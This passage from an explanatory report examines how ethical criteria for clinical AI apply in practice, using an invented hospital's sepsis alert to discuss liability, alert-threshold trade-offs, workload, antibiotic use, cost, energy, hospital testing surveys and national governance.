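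The usual argument against giving clinicians complete immunity is that negligence law already protects them. Courts ask what a reasonable clinician would have done, so a clinician is not negligent for missing an error that no reasonable clinician would have detected. The employer or its insurer usually pays anyway, and Sweden and Denmark compensate many injured patients without proof of fault. Complete immunity would also remove a reason for clinicians to check the software.

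The reply is convincing for errors that nobody could have noticed, but weaker for errors that look obvious afterwards. When a nurse dismisses a correct alert after a long run of false ones, her mistake is recorded, but the false alerts that made it likely may never be considered. In an online experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), US adults were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if software had flagged it. Judges, who decide most such cases in Europe, may be less prone to hindsight bias, but disciplinary panels and colleagues also assign blame.

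The hospital can reduce this risk by promising in writing that every review will examine staffing and the number of false alerts, and that nobody will face discipline for dismissing an alert after a proper check. In the man's case, the managers who assigned one nurse to two wards owe more of an explanation than she does.

### A completed trade-off record

The team considered earlier whether to lower the alert threshold. At Michigan, only 22% of the correct alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which makes the exchange worse than the earlier estimate of six nursing hours for each patient newly found. A completed record might look like this:

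| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Should the threshold fall from 6 to 5 on all adult wards? |
| Conflict | Fewer missed cases, against staff having time to judge each alert |
| Expected gain | Sensitivity rises from 33% to 50%. The software flags 238 more patients with sepsis a year, about 52 of whom would otherwise get antibiotics late. |
| Expected cost | 3,348 more false alerts a year. Nurses spend 558 more hours, or 11 for each of the 52 patients. Alerts rise from 10 to 20 a day. |
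| Main uncertainty | The gain disappears if tired staff wrongly dismiss a third of the correct alerts. |
| Who benefits and who pays | Patients with unrecognised sepsis benefit. Nurses and other patients on the ward pay. |
| Alternatives | A newer model; a second blood test before the alert sounds; a trial on two wards |
| Fixed limits | A sensitivity gap of at most five points between patients over and under 75. Positive predictive value would be 9.7%, which is already below the 10% that triggers an investigation. |
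| Decision | No change across the hospital. Three-month trial on two wards, with an extra nurse at night. |
| Dissent | The patient representative wanted the lower threshold everywhere, because late treatment can kill. |
| Owner and review | The medical director signs, and reviews the decision after three months or after any software update. |

The trial can show how many alerts nurses dismiss without a proper check, which is the main uncertainty. If the two wards treat 100 patients with sepsis in three months, the lower threshold would help about four of them, too few to show whether patients benefit. The hospital should also confirm that the vendor's instructions allow the new setting, since a change outside the permitted range might count as a substantial modification.

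Hospital lawyers may object to such a record because it would help a family sue by showing that the hospital knew a lower threshold would find more patients. But keeping the vendor's default setting is also a choice, and a hospital would find that choice harder to defend if it had never considered the alternative.

### Effects on work and antibiotic use

Of the expert group's criteria, societal and environmental well-being has received the least attention in guidance for hospitals. The self-assessment list has questions on work and skills, the environment, and society and democracy. The questions on society and democracy mention elections and fake news, which have little relevance to clinical tools such as sepsis alerts.

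The alert adds about 600 hours of nursing work a year, a little over a third of a full-time post, and will not replace anyone. Software that reads images could affect jobs more, as the 44% lower reading workload in the Swedish breast-screening trial suggests. The expert group asks organisations to consult workers and their representatives before introducing a system. The hospital should tell them where the 600 hours will come from and discuss the possible loss of skill covered earlier.

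Antibiotic use matters more to people outside the hospital, although the list has no question about it. If doctors gave antibiotics after one in ten of the 3,162 false alerts, 316 patients a year would receive drugs they might not need. Each unnecessary course can harm the patient and adds to antibiotic resistance, which harms people who were never in the hospital. The pharmacy can count how many courses doctors start after an alert and how many of these they stop within two days because they find no infection.

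### Cost and access between hospitals

A hospital pays for monitoring the alert as well as for the software licence. Suppose the nurse and the analyst who monitor it cost €40,000 a year. In the invented hospital, about 100 patients a year might be treated sooner, so monitoring costs €400 for each of them. A hospital with a seventh as many patients needs much the same monitoring, at a cost of about €2,800 for each patient treated sooner.

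The smaller hospital would also learn less for its money. With 50 sepsis patients a quarter, its estimate of sensitivity would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so it could easily miss a fall from 33% to 20%. But it may need a warning system more if it has fewer doctors at night. Small hospitals that use the same version of the system could pool their results and share an analyst, provided they also check that no single site is doing much worse than the others.

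### Energy use

A logistic regression needs so little computing that its energy use is not worth measuring, but a language model needs more. Google found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions.

If the invented hospital's patients stayed five days on average and a language model scored each of them every 15 minutes, it would handle 9.6 million prompts a year. At Google's figure, those prompts would use 2.3 megawatt-hours, less than a typical household uses in a year, and emit 288 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The true total could be many times higher, because ward notes are longer than most prompts and Google's figure leaves out training. The hospital should ask the vendor for a measurement on notes of realistic length.

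The care that follows an alert also causes emissions. Scott McAlister and colleagues (2020) estimated that a full blood count in Australian hospitals causes 116 grams of emissions. One extra blood count after each false alert would add 367 kilograms a year, more than the emissions from all the prompts in this example. Reducing false alerts would therefore help the environment as well as the nurses.

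### What belongs to the hospital and what to the ministry

| Effect | What the hospital can assess | What a health ministry should handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Hours per alert, night staffing, staff consultation | Training places and workforce planning |
| Antibiotics | Courses started after alerts and soon stopped | National resistance monitoring |
| Cost and access | Cost per patient treated sooner | Funding and shared testing for small hospitals |
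| Energy | The vendor's measured use, and extra tests | Common reporting rules for vendors, agreed with energy authorities |
| Compensation | Insurance, complaints and contract terms | A fund for patients whose vendor is insolvent |

The Product Liability Directive lets member states use or create compensation funds, preferably without public money, for injured people who can't collect because the liable company is insolvent. Many clinical software vendors are young companies, and if one fails, a family with a valid claim may have nobody to pay it. A hospital can ask for proof of the vendor's insurance before it signs a contract, but it can't insure patients across the country against a vendor's bankruptcy.

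## How far the criteria are applied in practice

Researchers often discuss ethical criteria for medical AI but seldom build them into software. Most US hospitals say they test their predictive models, though many don't test most of them for bias. Few European governments have issued ethics guidance or liability rules for AI in health care. A hospital that ran its sepsis alert silently for three months, tested it by patient group and set thresholds for switching it off would probably be doing more than most.

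### What research papers do with the principles

For *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) searched four databases and Google Scholar for papers up to December 2023 on AI for hospital inpatients. They kept the 673 that mentioned at least one of WHO's six principles. Two reviewers judged whether each paper treated a principle in depth or only mentioned it. Extended reasoning, worked examples and use in the study's own methods counted as depth. The last column covers the 44 papers that developed a particular clinical application.

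| WHO principle | In depth, all 673 papers | In depth, 44 papers building an application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusiveness and equity | 333 (49%) | 16 (36%) |
| Transparency and explainability | 304 (45%) | 21 (48%) |
| Autonomy | 283 (42%) | 12 (27%) |
| Responsibility and accountability | 193 (29%) | 3 (7%) |
| Well-being and safety | 177 (26%) | 5 (11%) |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 39 (6%) | 0 |

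83% of the papers addressed at least one principle in depth. This figure makes the field look better than it is, because the review left out every hospital AI paper that mentioned none of the principles. The average paper addressed two principles in depth, both before and after WHO published its guidance in 2021.

Ihaddouchen and colleagues conclude that the teams building applications rarely put the principles into practice, but they don't count how many did. They found that 35 of the 44 papers covered at least one principle in depth. Discussion alone was enough to qualify, so 35 is an upper limit on the number of papers that put a principle into practice. One paper that did described a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and showed doctors how the importance of each factor changed over time. A paper on AI in surgery called explainability a challenge but proposed no way to address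 it, and the reviewers counted that as a brief mention.

The low figure for safety may partly reflect the counting method. The reviewers counted a keyword only if the paper used it in an ethical context, so a paper with many careful accuracy tests might not have qualified. The low figure for responsibility is harder to explain this way, because few technical tests could replace a statement of who is accountable for an error.

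None of the 44 applications was in routine use. On a nine-level readiness scale, 31 were at level four or below. Only one team had tested its model in real time, and that model was not connected to patient care. The review therefore can't show how developers apply the principles once nurses rely on the software in routine care.

In *Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Biomedical Decision-Making Applications*, Mora-Cantallops, García-Barriocanal and Sicilia (2024) looked for papers published between January 2019 and April 2024 that put at least one of the expert group's seven requirements into practice, and found 50. Of these, 21 covered technical robustness and safety, mostly through ordinary accuracy testing, and few included a fail-safe.

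Another 13 covered human agency and oversight, but all through explainability. In one project, clinicians helped select the data and refine the model, but the developers did not plan how anyone would supervise it in use. For the sepsis alert, that would be like consulting nurses on the design but giving nobody the authority to switch it off.

None of the 50 papers dealt with environmental effects. Mora-Cantallops and colleagues assumed that all 50 met the societal part of the requirement because the developers of the systems meant to help patients. By that reasoning, an untested sepsis alert would also meet it.

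### Do hospitals test their models?

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology in US hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Fewer than half had tested for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, which McDill (2025) wrote for Nong's university.

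*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added data for the following year and separated hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only a few. The percentages are shares of hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Test | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
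| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch, at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures are close to the "most or all" rows for 2023, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few models. The trend is encouraging, particularly for bias. Still, in 2024 more than two in five hospitals did not report testing most of their models for bias.

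The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of the hospitals replied. The questionnaire also did not define "evaluated", so a hospital that compared a vendor's brochure with 20 patient records could give the same answer as one that ran a three-month silent trial. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. If the person who knows most about a hospital's software can't say whether anyone tested it, any test results are unlikely to influence decisions on the wards.

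Two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI. Three-quarters named more than one responsible body, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors all check the same models. The comparison holds only if each body knows its job. If four bodies share responsibility for a failing sepsis alert, each might wait for another to suspend it. The figures also don't show how many hospitals changed or withdrew a model after testing it, which would be better evidence of oversight than the existence of a committee.

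Hospitals have meanwhile adopted generative AI, which these questions did not cover. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% for predictive AI. The share with generative AI built into the health record appears to have risen from 32% to 61% in a year. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Richwine and colleagues did not report on testing. If such software leaves a fever out of a note, a sepsis model that reads notes will miss the fever too, so hospitals can't treat the software as purely administrative.

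No survey of similar size seems to cover European hospitals, so it is hard to say how many have an AI committee or even a list of the AI they use. The AI Act does not require a committee, but a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, recommends that hospitals set one up with clinical, legal and IT members and identify which AI systems they have. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of work on bias, cites evidence that such governance frameworks are not yet widespread.

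The hypothetical hospital should begin with a list of its decision support products. It can't monitor a high-risk system or keep its logs if nobody knows that the system arrived with a new scanner. One line per product would be enough, giving the owner, the version and the date of the last local test. The committee could then start with the products that have no test date.

### What governments have put in place

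WHO's European office surveyed the 53 countries of its region, which extends to Central Asia, between June 2024 and March 2025, and 50 replied. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers. The figure for diagnostics comes from WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025).

| In place | Countries, out of 50 |
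| --- | --- |
| AI strategy covering several sectors | 33 |
| AI-assisted diagnostics in use | 32 |
| Ethics guidance that covers AI in health | 14 |
| Agency that monitors AI in health care | 12 |
| Complaints process for people affected by AI | 5 |
| AI strategy for health | 4 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 |

Four of the 14 countries with ethics guidance had written it specifically for health, and another 19 countries had no ethics guidance. Kluge, who directs WHO's European office, told a press conference in July 2026 that almost 40% of countries still had no ethical guidance on AI in health (*Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, 2026). His figure matches the 19 countries in the survey, so it probably describes the position in early 2025.

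Countries counted in the survey as lacking liability standards for AI still have negligence law, and those in the EU also have product liability law, so the family of a patient harmed by software can sue. Most countries lack guidance on how those laws apply when, for example, a doctor follows a wrong score. The survey also ended before the EU's new product liability rules took effect. An EU country without its own ethics guidance can rely on the expert group's Guidelines and the AI Act, while a country outside the EU has less to rely on. Government coordinators answered the survey and interpreted its terms for themselves, so small differences between countries are unreliable.

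Patients had little part in national consultations on AI in health. ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025) reports that 36 countries had consulted stakeholders. Of these, apparently 81% had consulted government bodies and 75% AI developers, but only 42% had consulted patient associations and 22% the wider public. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* shows that EU members were somewhat more likely to consult than the WHO European Region as a whole. A ministry that consults developers but not patients will hear more about the cost of compliance than about missed diagnoses.

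### Work that nobody reports

Developers and hospitals may do more than they publish. Journal articles have word limits, and a hospital has little reason to publish its fallback plan. Mora-Cantallops and colleagues also searched only for papers with the word "trustworthy" in the title or abstract. A paper that compared a model's sensitivity in men and women but did not use that word in either place would not be among the 50.

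Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA had released from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles. They excluded 586 summaries for containing nothing relevant. Of the remaining 519, none had evidence on all six principles, and 128 had evidence on none.

| FUTURE-AI principle | Summaries with evidence, out of 519 |
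| --- | --- |
| Robustness | 299 (57.6%) |
| Universality | 174 (33.5%) |
| Usability | 136 (26.2%) |
| Fairness | 130 (25.0%) |
| Traceability | 43 (8.3%) |
| Explainability | 18 (3.5%) |

These percentages leave out 586 summaries, so they are too high for devices as a whole. If those summaries contained no evidence on any principle, only 391 of the 1,105 (35%) did, and 12% had evidence on fairness. A positive score required only some evidence, regardless of its quality. Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% over the five years, while reporting on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The share of summaries covering at least three principles did not clearly change.

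Salih and colleagues acknowledge that an item may be missing because the manufacturer did not do the work or because the summary left it out. The summaries are short public documents, and the FDA sees much more. In earlier work by Fehr and colleagues on European products, companies answered far more questions when asked directly than vendors answer in public, but could not answer them all, which fits both explanations. This comparison is only a rough guide to how much goes unpublished, because the products and questions differed and companies that agree to take part are probably more open than most.

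Surveys overstate the amount of testing, because hospitals have a reason to describe their testing generously. The true amount probably lies between what papers and summaries show and what hospitals report, but nobody has measured it by inspecting a sample of hospitals. An inspector could ask each hospital for the most recent bias test of its sepsis model, which any hospital that had done one could find within a day.

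### Why application lags

The most common explanation for the limited use of the criteria in practice is that they are vague. Ihaddouchen and colleagues argue that the guidelines from WHO and the European Commission are too abstract for developers, and Adib and colleagues say that most frameworks describe what ethical AI should achieve without explaining how. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, three health projects tried the online version of the expert group's questionnaire. It was easy to complete, but its recommendations were long and hard to apply, so the researchers wrote a simpler list.

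The vagueness of some criteria could partly explain why they get less attention than others. Kowald and colleagues point out that developers can test robustness with established metrics, whereas human-centred requirements need judgments about ethics, law and culture. Robustness is also the principle that manufacturers report most often. But energy use gets the least attention, even though it is easy to measure in kilowatt-hours. Ihaddouchen and colleagues offer better reasons for that neglect. Reporting standards seldom include energy use, funders and regulators rarely require it, and it seems less urgent than accuracy or safety.

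Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in Nong's study, local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. These hospitals are more likely to employ people who can do the testing. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and her colleagues list possible reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentives, underestimating the possible harm and believing that nobody requires testing. The survey can't show which of these reasons matters most.

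Missing standards only partly excuse gaps in applying the criteria. The EU's standards bodies have finished only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, so vendors can't yet look up how much bias testing is enough. But a hospital doesn't need a standard to count how many sepsis patients its software missed last quarter.

If a vendor won't describe its training data, the hospital can only guess which kinds of patients were missing from it. The hospital can still measure the model's sensitivity on its own wards, because that requires only the model's scores and the patients' diagnoses. It should refuse to sign a contract that forbids this.

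Penalties would address several of these causes, because an organisation that could lose money would find the staff to do the tests. Adib and colleagues note that ethical principles often replace regulation but cannot be enforced, and that commercial interests can override them. The AI Act will introduce enforceable duties for medical devices only from August 2028, and its duties on accuracy and bias fall mainly on vendors. A hospital that follows the vendor's instructions and monitors the system in some way may still breach no explicit rule, even if it never measures whether the alert works on its own wards.

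If an inspector fines hospitals for failing to document a bias test, some will produce the document without thinking about bias. Regulators could reduce this by checking results, for example by comparing the number of missed cases a hospital reports in each age group with its records.

### Does applying the criteria help patients?

None of these reviews and surveys compared patients treated where developers or hospitals applied the criteria with patients treated where they did not. In the AI-PROGNOSIS and Copenhagen case studies, neither team measured what its assessment changed. Saad and colleagues describe the evidence on the practical use of such frameworks as limited.

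There is better evidence that individual checks find real faults. Testing at Michigan showed that the first Epic sepsis model was much less accurate there than its vendor had reported, and an audit by race exposed the care-management software that treated cost as a measure of illness. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, researchers at the University of California's health system in Davis compared their own model's predictions of who would need unplanned hospital care with what happened over the next 12 months, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. A check like this can reveal that the model underestimates one group's needs, but patients gain only if the health system then corrects the score and has nurses free to call the people the model missed.

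Research on surgical checklists offers a useful comparison because it has measured their effects on patients. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a WHO safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists and found no significant fall in deaths. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and trained their staff, which may explain the difference. Neither study was randomised. Similarly, results from a few hospitals committed to applying AI criteria may not carry over when all hospitals are required to apply them.

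Checks also have drawbacks for patients. If the sepsis alert brings earlier treatment to 100 patients a year, a three-month silent run delays that benefit for about 25 of them. If the alert doesn't work on these wards, skipping the run wastes about 150 hours of nursing time in the same three months and gives staff false reassurance about patients it does not flag. The silent run seems worthwhile for an alert whose accuracy is so doubtful. For software that several randomised trials have shown to save lives, a shorter run, just long enough to catch a broken data feed, would be more reasonable.

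A trial could test the criteria directly by randomly assigning some hospitals to a full assessment and others to buy software as usual. It would have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. The earlier estimate of 6,000 sepsis patients in each arm, to detect a fall in mortality of two percentage points, assumed that patients are randomised individually. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information when whole hospitals are randomised. If 1% of the variation in deaths lies between hospitals, the trial would need about 64 hospitals of the invented hospital's size in each arm for one year. The assessment would probably change mortality by less than two percentage points, so the trial would need even more hospitals.

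Smaller studies could measure earlier effects, such as how many models hospitals reject, reconfigure or switch off after an assessment, and how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics. A health ministry that planned to pay for assessments anyway could offer them to hospitals in random order and compare the hospitals already assessed with those still waiting.
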